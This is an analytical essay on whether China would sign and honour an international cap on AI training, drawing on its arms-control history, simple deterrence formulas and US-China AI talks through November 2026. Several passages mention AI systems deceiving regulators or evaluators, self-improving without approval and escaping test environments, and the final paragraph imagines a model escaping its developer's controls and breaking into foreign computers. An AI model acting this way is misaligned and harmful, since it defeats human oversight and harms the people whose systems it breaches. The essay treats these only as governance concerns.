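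Washington has shown that it can restrain its own companies. It used export controls to keep two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, according to the Center for American Progress, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of another model. But *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) explains that officials acted at least partly to keep the models away from Chinese users, and quotes the official aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Such controls limit who may use a model but don't stop its developer from training a better one.

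Chinese inspectors in American data centres would reassure Beijing more than speeches would. They would have to work quickly, because China also needs time to respond to an American breach. Gan's main example assumes that the time available stays at 12 months throughout the pause. If it shrinks as American companies add chips, and a year of full-speed progress is enough for a decisive lead, cooperation can hold only until month 12.4 of the pause.

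## Who in China would decide and who would have to obey

If foreign norms changed China's arms control policy in the 1990s, they did so through perhaps a hundred diplomats, weapons scientists and military officers who spent years talking with foreigners. Some of them then argued for restraint in Beijing. China now has AI safety experts with similar foreign contacts. But the ministries responsible for economic growth have far more say over AI than they had over nuclear tests, and the safety experts have no department of their own.

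Private companies and local governments would also have to obey a training limit, whereas the test ban required only a few state laboratories to stop testing. If other countries discovered a forbidden training run in China, they would have to work out who had decided to carry it out.

### How China acquired arms control experts

In 1982, two years after China joined the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, its foreign ministry set up a disarmament team of five officials. The next year the ministry created the post of disarmament ambassador and gave it to Qian Jiadong, who had no arms control experience but had the trust of senior leaders. By 1997 the team had grown to 15, according to Medeiros. That autumn the ministry turned it into a full department with about 40 staff, although the government was cutting jobs elsewhere.

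The armed forces also sent people to Geneva, including more than twenty military intelligence officers over the years. Nuclear weapons scientists began working on arms control in the late 1980s. In 1988 they helped organise a seminar in Beijing for 58 Chinese and 8 foreign participants. By 2000 the seminar drew 97 Chinese and 50 foreign participants. Stanford University hosted more than 20 Chinese specialists, and some of the first went home and founded arms control programmes, including one at the National Defence University. Meetings with the US National Academy of Sciences led Chinese scientists to form a group that later discussed China's own policies on testing and missile defence.

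Foreign contact therefore helped create Chinese institutions, which fits the socialization reading. But people can also study a rule to get around it. In the early 1990s, Chinese missile exporters set up a research network that studied foreign arms markets and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Medeiros concludes that they mainly wanted to know how much they could still sell.

### When the experts won

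The experts had their greatest influence on the test ban. Gill and Medeiros report that Sha Zukang, China's disarmament ambassador during the talks and later the first head of the new department, was especially active in putting the foreign ministry's case to military leaders. The ministry also had some support inside the army. In January 1994, as negotiations began, Zou Yunhua, a serving officer who worked on the Chinese delegation, called a test ban "an inevitable development". Zou's remark fits Johnston's account of officials who bring an institution's thinking home, although Zou could have considered a ban inevitable without believing in it.

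The experts had much less influence over missile sales. Before the Saudi deal of 1988, American officials gave the foreign ministry's American department a draft of the new missile guidelines. According to one former Chinese diplomat, the department did not know that another part of the ministry was negotiating a sale that went against the guidelines. The ministry suggested changes to limit the diplomatic damage, but senior officials overruled it. Ten years later the army moved its main arms control office into a new weapons department under General Cao Gangchuan, who had played an important part in the Saudi sale.

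After four decades of contact, China's approach to arms control still gives priority to military strength. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025) describes a tradition of protecting military modernization, putting capability ahead of reassurance and maintaining a high level of secrecy. If the diplomats had persuaded the armed forces that mutual restraint was valuable, this tradition would probably have weakened more. Wu attributes the tradition partly to China's position as the weaker nuclear power, so some officials might accept a norm in principle but still think China too weak to follow it.

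China's AI safety experts would also need leaders willing to overrule the opponents of a limit, and those opponents would be more powerful than the weapons laboratories were in 1996.

### Who would decide on AI

The Party's top leaders would make the final decision on an AI limit. Since March 2023 they have had a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct policy, and the science ministry serves as its administrative office, according to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) instead places a national AI governance committee at the top of AI policy. That probably overstates the committee's power, because it is best known for publishing ethical principles and cannot overrule ministries.

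| Body | Main interest in AI | Likely role in a training limit | Contact with foreign AI safety experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leadership and its science and technology commission | Growth, self-reliance and political control | Takes the decision | Mostly indirect, through Chinese scientists |
| NDRC, the economic planning agency | Investment and growth | Defends the AI Plus programme | Little in public |
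| Industry ministry | AI in factories, and Chinese chips | Speaks for manufacturers | Some, through its research institutes |
| Cyberspace regulator | Control of online content, data and security | Probably enforces the limit | Some, through experts who write standards |
| Armed forces | Weapons, intelligence and secrecy | Resist limits and inspection | Very little by serving officers |
| Foreign ministry | Relations abroad and a voice in global rules | Negotiates, and is the likeliest supporter | Regular, at the United Nations and in AI talks |

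The ratings in the last column are rough because Chinese ministries publish little about such meetings, but the bodies that would lose the most from a limit seem to have the least contact. The cyberspace regulator may be less reluctant than the others, since a limit would give it more companies to license and inspect. It has already worked with the planning agency and the industry ministry on the May 2026 policy for AI agents, so its officials know how to bargain with them.

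The foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, as well as for nuclear weapons and missiles, The Straits Times reports. Its officials have decades of experience with treaties, but the ministry does not control the main talks with Washington. One of its officials co-chaired the first government dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The September 2026 dialogue, however, took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so they may be good at exchanging access to chips for restraint on AI. They are less likely to spend years on the technical discussions through which Johnston thinks officials change their minds.

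The new dialogue could still bring technical people together. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began similar exchanges in 1995, with workshops on verification and securing nuclear material. Those exchanges stopped in 1999, after Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. American accusations that Chinese companies copy American models could end AI exchanges the same way.

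### What safety experts can carry upward

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of universities, laboratories and state research institutes that appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its founders set it up largely to represent China abroad. Its members can explain foreign test results to officials and tell foreigners which proposals Beijing might consider, but they cannot order a company to stop training AI models or promise that the army will stop.

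China created a similar body for arms control in 2001. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association answered to the foreign ministry, although officials presented it as the country's first non-governmental organisation in the field. According to Medeiros, the government wanted it partly to spread official positions among scholars who were talking to foreigners. Such an association also passes scholars' ideas to officials, so a foreign expert who hears a Chinese member support a limit cannot easily tell whether the idea came from the government or is one that scholars are proposing to it.

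Unofficial dialogues give experts more room to disagree with their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019, and it helps inform official talks. Neither government has publicly endorsed its latest proposals, which include limits on AI in nuclear command and a hotline for AI incidents. On a related subject, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither military is known to have given up anything as a result, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether experts could win support for limits that require military sacrifices.

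Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where leading Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement that AI systems should not improve themselves without human approval or deceive the people who regulate them. Both dangers appear in the latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The scientists may have helped to get them included, but Chinese officials could also have learned about them from the incidents of 2026.

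Some scientists can reach the leadership without going through a ministry. Gao Wen, who later co-wrote the paper on self-improving AI and an intelligence explosion, lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018, as did Zheng Nanning, another AI scientist, in April 2025. Such a lecture gives a scientist much less access than the planning agency has, because it lasts only an afternoon and the agency reports to the leaders continually.

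Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and rank them. If he is right, more meetings between experts would add little, and foreign governments that want to persuade China should try to involve officials from the planning agency, the industry ministry and the army. Chinese military officers learned arms control in the 1980s by serving in Geneva, but there is no permanent negotiation on AI where their successors could do the same.

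### From a few laboratories to thousands of companies

In 1996 China's leaders could stop nuclear testing by giving an order to a few state laboratories and the military test site. The scientists had no private investors to satisfy and no legal supplier of plutonium other than the state.

The number of organisations that would have to obey a training limit depends on the threshold. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that renting enough chips for 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, costs about $1.7 million. Thousands of Chinese companies could afford that, as could universities and investment funds. At 10^26 FLOP the cost rises to about $170 million, which far fewer organisations could afford. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that governments can concentrate on 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies, because frontier training needs expensive, visible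 infrastructure. That is plausible if the threshold is high.

Cloud providers could help by refusing large computing jobs from customers who do not explain them. But Alibaba and Tencent rent out chips and also train their own models, so each would be policing itself as well as its customers. Some developers, including Zhipu and MiniMax, are also publicly listed. Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says investor pressure can make a company release products faster or, if money runs short, postpone training.

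Local governments would find it hard to be neutral, because they compete for AI companies and sometimes own part of them. In March 2025 alone, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. If Beijing asked those cities to report a suspicious training run at Zhipu, they would risk their own money by doing so.

China's ban on bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, uses large numbers of specialised chips, shows how enforcement can fail. In 2021 Beijing ordered miners to shut down. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that China's share of world mining fell from nearly half that spring to zero in July, then rose to about a fifth by September. Some miners had probably never stopped and had only hidden their location. AI training would be harder to hide because its chips need fast connections to one another, while mining machines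 can work separately in many small buildings.

Beijing had trouble with its own officials too. Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, supported a mining company against national policy and told local departments to falsify statistics and reclassify its electricity use. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2023 for abuse of power and taking bribes, but the company had been mining for years before he was punished.

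### Rules that begin at launch

Beijing already has several ways to control AI companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public may have to pass a security assessment and file details with the cyberspace regulator before launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this filing. The regulator also has the legal power to inspect a provider's training data and algorithms, which foreign inspectors would struggle to obtain.

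Almost all of this applies only to developers that offer a service to the Chinese public. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop a model without offering it to the public, so a company could train a very large model for its own use without being covered. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service. A limit on training would have to apply before the model exists, so Beijing would need a new rule requiring developers to report large training runs in advance.

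The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers training more directly. In it, a national standards committee lists self-improving models, models that deceive evaluators and models that escape test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. It also doesn't give outside evaluators the right to enter a laboratory while a model is in training.

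Chinese companies often follow official guidance anyway, because the government can hurt them in other ways. In November 2020 regulators stopped a share sale of about $37 billion by Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A warning from Beijing would probably be enough to stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from starting a forbidden training run. A small company unknown to Beijing would have less to fear until someone reported it.

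### Three kinds of breach

A forbidden training run could happen in China because leaders ordered it, because officials knew about it and let it continue, or because the government tried to prevent it and failed. Under the formula for keeping an agreement, leaders would order a breach only if their gain from cheating outweighed the expected penalty and any norm they had internalized. A breach they tried to stop would be almost no evidence of what they believe.

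China's arms exports show all three patterns, though some of the sales broke no promise. The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, secretly approves the most sensitive deals, such as the sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. After China promised in 1988 to stop sending Silkworm missiles to Iran, it kept helping Iran build its own version, and the government at least tolerated this help. Beijing also could not supervise thousands of small exporters, much as it later could not supervise the small foam makers that used banned CFC-11.

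The sale of ring magnets to Pakistan was harder to classify. The seller belonged to the state-owned nuclear corporation, but the order was worth only about $70,000, and China said its leaders had not known about it. The United States found no evidence that the Chinese government had deliberately helped Pakistan's weapons programme, and it imposed no sanctions once China made its 1996 promise.

This excuse could be valuable to a government that cheats on purpose. Let b be the chance that other countries believe a private company acted alone and therefore impose no penalty. China then keeps the limit if

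g < p(1 − b)(L + S) + N

Suppose a government would gain 10 from cheating and lose 40 if exposed, and N is zero. Without an excuse, inspectors need a 25% chance of catching the breach to deter it. If others would believe the excuse half the time, inspectors need a 50% chance. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore do well to act through a private company, which would give it that excuse.

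| Evidence | Leaders ordered it | Officials tolerated it | The government failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and site | Military or secret state facility, or chips missing from China's declaration | A data centre that local officials know well | Rented chips, perhaps under several names |
| Money | Central or military budget | Local subsidies or a city's investment fund | The company's own money |
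| Records | An official exemption from reporting | Warnings that nobody followed up | False records that deceived the regulator too |
| Response to exposure | Denial and blocked access | A small fine, or a long delay | Rapid closure, prosecution and shared evidence |
| Afterwards | The work moves to another secret site | Similar cases appear in the same places | Cases become rarer |

No single row would show whether the government was behind a breach. A state can prosecute a company that was following its orders, and an embarrassed government may block access to a site even if it had nothing to do with the breach. Evidence from before the breach was exposed is more reliable, because officials had less reason to stage it for foreigners. If Chinese regulators had been finding and reporting violations for years, other countries could more easily believe that they had missed one.

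A treaty could hold each government responsible for every training run on its territory, which would make blaming a company a less useful excuse. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which China joined in 1983, already makes governments responsible for what their private companies do in space. But if Beijing faced the same penalty for a company's breach as for its own, it would have a reason to hide the company's breach instead of reporting it. A lighter penalty for violations that a government finds and reports itself would help, provided the government also hands over the chip records and lets inspectors question the people involved.

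## What each reading predicts, tested against China's conduct so far

The two readings predict different choices only when an agreement's drawbacks for China would somewhat outweigh its material benefits. If the drawbacks are far greater, both readings predict that China will refuse, and if they are smaller, both predict that it will sign. China has not yet had to decide on an AI agreement in that middle range. It has joined talks and made pledges since 2024, but these have required it to give up so little that both readings can explain them.

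### Whether China would sign

The table applies the formula for joining to illustrative numbers on an arbitrary scale. They are not estimates, since nobody has measured any of these quantities.

| | Test ban, 1996 | Compute cap, no side payment | Compute cap, moderate payment | Compute cap, large payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, the rival's restraint | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| R, lower shared danger | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
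| P, side payments | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| S, standing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N, internalized norms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All benefits | 5 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Material benefits only (D + R + P) | 1 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| E, growth forgone | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| M, military capability forgone | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| X, secrets exposed | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All costs | 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With these numbers, China signs the test ban because the benefits of 5 exceed the costs of 4. A government that cared only about the material benefits, which were worth 1, would have refused. On either reading, China rejects a compute cap without a side payment, since even the full benefits of 13 are less than the costs of 15. A payment of 3 raises the full benefits to 16, which is enough if China cares about standing and norms, but it raises the material benefits only to 12. A payment of 7 raises the material benefits to 16, so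 China accepts on either reading. The two readings give different predictions only for payments between 2 and 6.

Changing one cost can have the same effect. If the payment stays at 3 but the treaty bans only new frontier training, the growth forgone (E) falls from 6 to 2. Total costs drop to 11, below the material benefits of 12, so China signs on either reading. If the treaty also caps the country's total computing power and E rises to 8, costs reach 17 and China refuses on either reading. Standing and norms affect the decision only when E is between 3 and 7.

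Supporters of the instrumental reading would object to the numbers for the test ban. Stopping four other nuclear powers from testing was arguably worth more than 1 to China, and Japanese loans may have been at stake. If D were 3 and P were 2, China would have signed even if it didn't care what anyone thought, so the example cannot show which reading is right about 1996.

Leaving S out altogether is also harsh, because a calculating government values a reputation that gets it better terms later. If S consists entirely of the value of such a reputation, the readings' predictions differ only for payments between 2 and 3.

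In this example, standing and norms cover the whole cost of the test ban but only about a quarter of the cost of a compute cap. Even if standing decided the matter in 1996, it might not be enough for AI. Standing could be worth more this time. If most of the world feared AI and blamed any country that refused a limit, S might be 6, and China would sign without a payment. But many of the developing countries whose criticism China felt in 1996 have so far wanted access to AI more than limits on it.

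### Whether China would cheat

Suppose China has joined, and secretly training a forbidden model would bring it a gain (g) of 4. If exposed, it would lose 8 in material terms (L) and 3 in standing. The internalized norm is again worth 1. These numbers are also illustrative.

| What Chinese officials care about | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|
| Material losses, standing and an internalized norm | (4 − 1) / (8 + 3) = 27% |
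| Material losses and reputation | 4 / (8 + 3) = 36% |
| Material losses only | 4 / 8 = 50% |

China would comply in all three cases if inspectors had a 60% chance of catching a violation, and cheat in all three if they had a 20% chance. The fairest version of the instrumental reading counts reputation, so the readings' predictions differ only when the chance of detection is between 27 and 36%. Outsiders could hardly test the readings in such a narrow range, because they would have to know how likely Chinese officials thought they were to be caught.

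The range would widen if officials came to believe in the limit. With N at 3, a 9% chance of detection would be enough. But the gain from cheating would probably grow over the same years, as chips and methods improved. If g rose from 4 to 6 while N rose from 1 to 3, the chance needed would still be 27%.

Finke expects the material losses from a violation to be small. He assumes that neither government could switch off the other's AI systems and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. If L were only 2, deterrence would require a 60% chance of detection with the norm and 80% without it. A government that cared about neither reputation nor norms would cheat even if it were certain to be caught.

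Finke's assumption may be too pessimistic, because China would also lose American restraint, which could be worth a great deal. He mentions a stronger arrangement in which members hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt it by withholding them. That would raise L considerably, but Beijing has already objected to the possibility that Nvidia could shut down chips remotely.

### Predictions at five points

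| Stage | Socialization reading | Instrumental reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entering talks | China sends technical experts and keeps attending when it gains little | China attends while talks bring it trade benefits, information or relief from pressure |
| Bargaining over terms | It gives way when countries it identifies with criticise it, even without payment | It gives way in return for something, and seeks loopholes |
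| Carrying out the limit | It obeys even where inspectors cannot see, and reports breaches by its own companies | It complies best where detection is likely |
| A crisis | Officials try to keep the agreement out of the dispute | China suspends cooperation to put pressure on Washington |
| Withdrawal | China accepts some losses before leaving and asks for new terms first | It leaves once the costs exceed the material benefits and the value of its reputation |

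Attending talks is weak evidence for either reading because it requires little of China and can be useful. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials value AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn the same things about the United States. Continuing to send the same technical experts for years while Washington gave China nothing in return would be more revealing.

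The readings differ over what makes China offer concessions in bargaining. During the test ban talks it made several without an obvious return for each, but it also insisted on the strict terms that have kept the treaty out of force. On military AI, it has so far endorsed general principles but been more careful about detail. It supported a broad call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in 2023, but did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed a more specific document in Seoul the following year. Neither text was binding, so even a small step towards detail seems to have mattered to Beijing.

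Once a limit is in force, the most useful evidence would be how China behaves where inspectors cannot see. Outsiders would rarely learn this, though they might find out years later from a defector or an archive. China could also report a breach that nobody else had noticed. A purely calculating government would do that only if it expected the breach to come out anyway or wanted to build trust for a later bargain.

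### What a crisis would do

China has often suspended talks with Washington during disputes over Taiwan. In 1992, after the United States agreed to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, China stopped attending talks among the five biggest arms exporters on restraining sales to the Middle East. In July 2024 it put new nuclear arms control talks on hold over further American arms sales to Taiwan.

China has even suspended talks meant to prevent accidents. The US and Chinese navies and air forces have met since 1998 to reduce the risk of collisions. According to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, China broke off these meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have since taken place twice a year. The two militaries also met in Washington in early November 2026 to discuss crisis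 communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

The suspensions support the instrumental reading, because China gave up a safety measure that also protected its own pilots to express anger about something else. But China did not leave the CWC or resume nuclear testing over Taiwan. A treaty with many members and its own inspectors may therefore survive a crisis better than an arrangement between Beijing and Washington, since breaking it would offend many countries outside the quarrel.

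A crisis would also make cheating more tempting. If Washington had already imposed heavy sanctions over Taiwan, it would have fewer left to threaten over AI. If L fell from 8 to 4, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 27% to 43% with an internalized norm, and from 36% to 57% without one. China might also turn inspectors away at the same time, which would lower the actual chance of detection.

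### Leaving the agreement

China has never formally withdrawn from a major arms control treaty, but most of those treaties required it to give up so little that it had no reason to leave. An AI limit could require it to give up much more over time. Finke examined how eight earlier agreements handle termination and found that none contains specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly regulate how a member can leave early. The naval treaty of 1922 required two years' notice but no reason. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice and an explanation of the extraordinary events behind the decision.

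For AI, Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when the limit could safely be raised. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

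A four-month notice period would suit the United States better than China, because China would have little time to prepare before the United States, with several times its computing power, started training again. China would probably want a longer notice period while it is behind, but might prefer a shorter one if it caught up.

The exit terms also affect how much standing China would lose by leaving. If the agreement continues until someone withdraws, other countries can blame whoever gives notice. If it expires after five years unless everyone renews it, China could decline to renew and would face much less blame. If a treaty has no exit clause, a member usually cannot withdraw on its own under the general law of treaties, unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Many states still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear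 Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though that treaty has an exit clause.

China would join the compute cap with a large side payment on either reading. If its chip factories have done well after five years and American restraint is worth only 4 to it, down from 6, the material benefits would be 14 against costs of 15. A government that counted only material benefits would leave, while one that also valued standing and norms would stay, because its total benefits would be 18. But if the agreement simply expired and nobody blamed China for refusing to renew, S would be close to zero. Benefits would then equal costs, and even a government with some belief in the limit might let it lapse.

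Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Without the clause, withdrawing would do more damage to China's reputation, but China would probably be less willing to join, especially since nobody knows what AI will be worth in five years.

### Signing in order to cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) goes further than the instrumental reading and argues that China wants international limits on AI because it "intends to cheat". Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not comply. They add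 that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down.

The formulas can show when this strategy would pay. Take the compute cap without a side payment and a government with no internalized norm. Honest membership would bring it 12, including reputation, and cost it 15, so it would refuse. If it planned to cheat, it could add a gain of 4 but would face an expected penalty of 11p, where p is the chance of detection. It would sign if

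12 + 4 − 11p > 15

or when p is below 1/11, about 9%. Signing in order to cheat is therefore a real danger if inspection is very weak. With better inspection, the same government would stay out. The calculation also gives the cheater the full benefit of lower shared danger, which is generous. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of AI, a secret Chinese project would destroy part of that benefit too.

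The claim that China wants an AI treaty is only partly true. Beijing has called for global AI rules and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as an attempt to write the rules itself. But these proposals do not include a ceiling on training. If Beijing hoped to trap the United States in a limit, it would presumably be asking for one. Instead, Chinese state newspapers attacked the American calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Beijing could be hiding its interest to get better terms, but then it is hard to say what evidence would show that it does not want a limit.

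The argument about the rule of law is stronger. An American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, press investigations and employees who talk to Congress. A Chinese company acting on the Party's orders would face less of this at home. However, the United States can lawfully leave a treaty, as it did with the treaty limiting missile defences, so its courts would not guarantee lasting restraint.

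Dodge and Hochberg rely mostly on trade for evidence that China would cheat. They say China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to avoid the duties. China's record at the World Trade Organization is more mixed, since it has usually complied at least on paper.

Dodge and Hochberg's examples from arms control are the Soviet Union and Germany after the First World War. The victors imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany, so German violations are weak evidence of how states behave when they join a treaty voluntarily. The Soviet case is better evidence, because its secret germ weapons programme is exactly the kind of violation they fear.

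The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on germ weapons, which had no inspectors. When it built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of the treaty on missile defences, American satellites found it in 1983, and Moscow admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The difference suggests that a state willing to cheat still pays attention to what others can see. Chinese suppliers have broken or bent export promises, and China faces an unproven charge of secret nuclear testing. But there is no known case so far of China signing an arms control treaty as cover for a programme it meant to continue.

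Their case depends most on the claim that verification is impossible. They note that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no visible change for an inspector to find. That is correct, but inspectors enforcing a training limit would not have to judge how people use a model. They say that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

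Dodge and Hochberg also point out that existing chip controls work badly. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. These cases are a good warning about hidden chips. But Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, denying China chips and remote computing as completely as possible, would also require Washington to find out where the chips are. If governments could track chips well enough for that policy to work, they could track them much better under a treaty.

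The article ends with a weaker claim, that China will take part in AI arms control only as far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. This is close to the ordinary instrumental reading, and it is consistent with China keeping an agreement honestly. The danger of a treaty signed in bad faith is greatest for a ban on AI research, the hardest limit to verify, and smaller for a limit on very large training runs at declared data centres.

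### The record of talks and pledges

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again in this format before President Biden left office. According to Chow, the two governments did not agree to a new round until a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Geneva talks took only a few Chinese officials' time. The long gap afterward counts slightly against the socialization reading, which relies on regular contact, but the United States also changed presidents and priorities during that period.

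In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, and both governments reported the agreement in their accounts of the meeting. China probably gave up nothing by agreeing, because the Party keeps tight control of nuclear weapons and would hardly want to hand that control to a machine. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, so China might have looked reckless if it had kept refusing. Either a wish for standing or having nothing to give up would explain China's decision.

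The next agreement came in September 2026, when the two governments announced the AI incident channel after the summit in Washington. Earlier that week, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to China's commerce ministry. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet again by November. The dialogue also covers methods of testing models, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow AI development.

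Xi used the Washington summit to call for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This won China some credit as the more responsible power at very little risk, since Trump was unlikely to respond by proposing a strict limit. Xi's call is consistent with wanting only standing and with sincerely wanting safeguards.

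The incident channel could eventually be a greater burden on China. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI. China would find it much easier to report an accident than an attack by its own security services. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, so for now China has promised little that it could break.

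McGuire said the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. That instrumental explanation fits the failure to discuss a limit. But Washington had not offered a limit either, so China did not have to refuse one.

### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. China's foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's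 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA reports that neither government put the understanding into a written statement.

How much the Chinese army would give up under this promise depends on what "involved" means. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. The army would give up almost nothing in the first case but could give up a good deal in the second, because it hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, as Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA. China chose to leave the wording vague, as it has tended to do on missile exports, though the United States has not defined the term either.

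Nobody has explained what Trump's "joint guardrails" would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Trump had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. The guardrails may be a serious proposal, but China hasn't yet had to decide whether to accept any specific terms.

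The timing of the meeting is a little more informative than the pledge. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department issued its new rule on advanced chips and overseas data centres three days before the meeting. China did not cancel the meeting or publicly end the AI dialogue. If its leaders talked about AI only to get chips, we might expect them to have reacted more strongly.

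But China had other reasons to stay. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that earlier summits had produced a $30 billion framework for cutting tariffs and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. The new controls may therefore have seemed less important to Beijing than the truce. Beijing may also have wanted to preserve a working relationship on AI safety, but the trade benefits are enough to explain its behaviour.

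The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. By 28 November there was no public report that it had taken place. Udinmwen (2026) wrote that day in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Centrum.cz reports that they have published neither rules nor a way of checking them.

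| Event | What China agreed to | Cost to China | Does it separate the readings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Discussing AI risks | Officials' time | No, though the long gap afterwards slightly favours the instrumental reading |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Probably none | No |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Exchanging testing methods and warning of serious incidents | Small until there is an incident to report | Not yet |
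| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, by the American account | None unless the two sides define it strictly | No |

The incident channel is the most likely of these arrangements to produce a real test. Suppose a Chinese model escaped its developer's controls and broke into a foreign company's computers. If the company had already traced the attack to China, Beijing would lose little by reporting it and could gain some credit for honesty. If the model had instead escaped its controls but stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, nobody abroad would know, and a report would embarrass the developer and reveal what its model could do. If Beijing kept reporting these internal escapes even when Washington gave it nothing in return, its conduct would be hard to explain by material interests alone.
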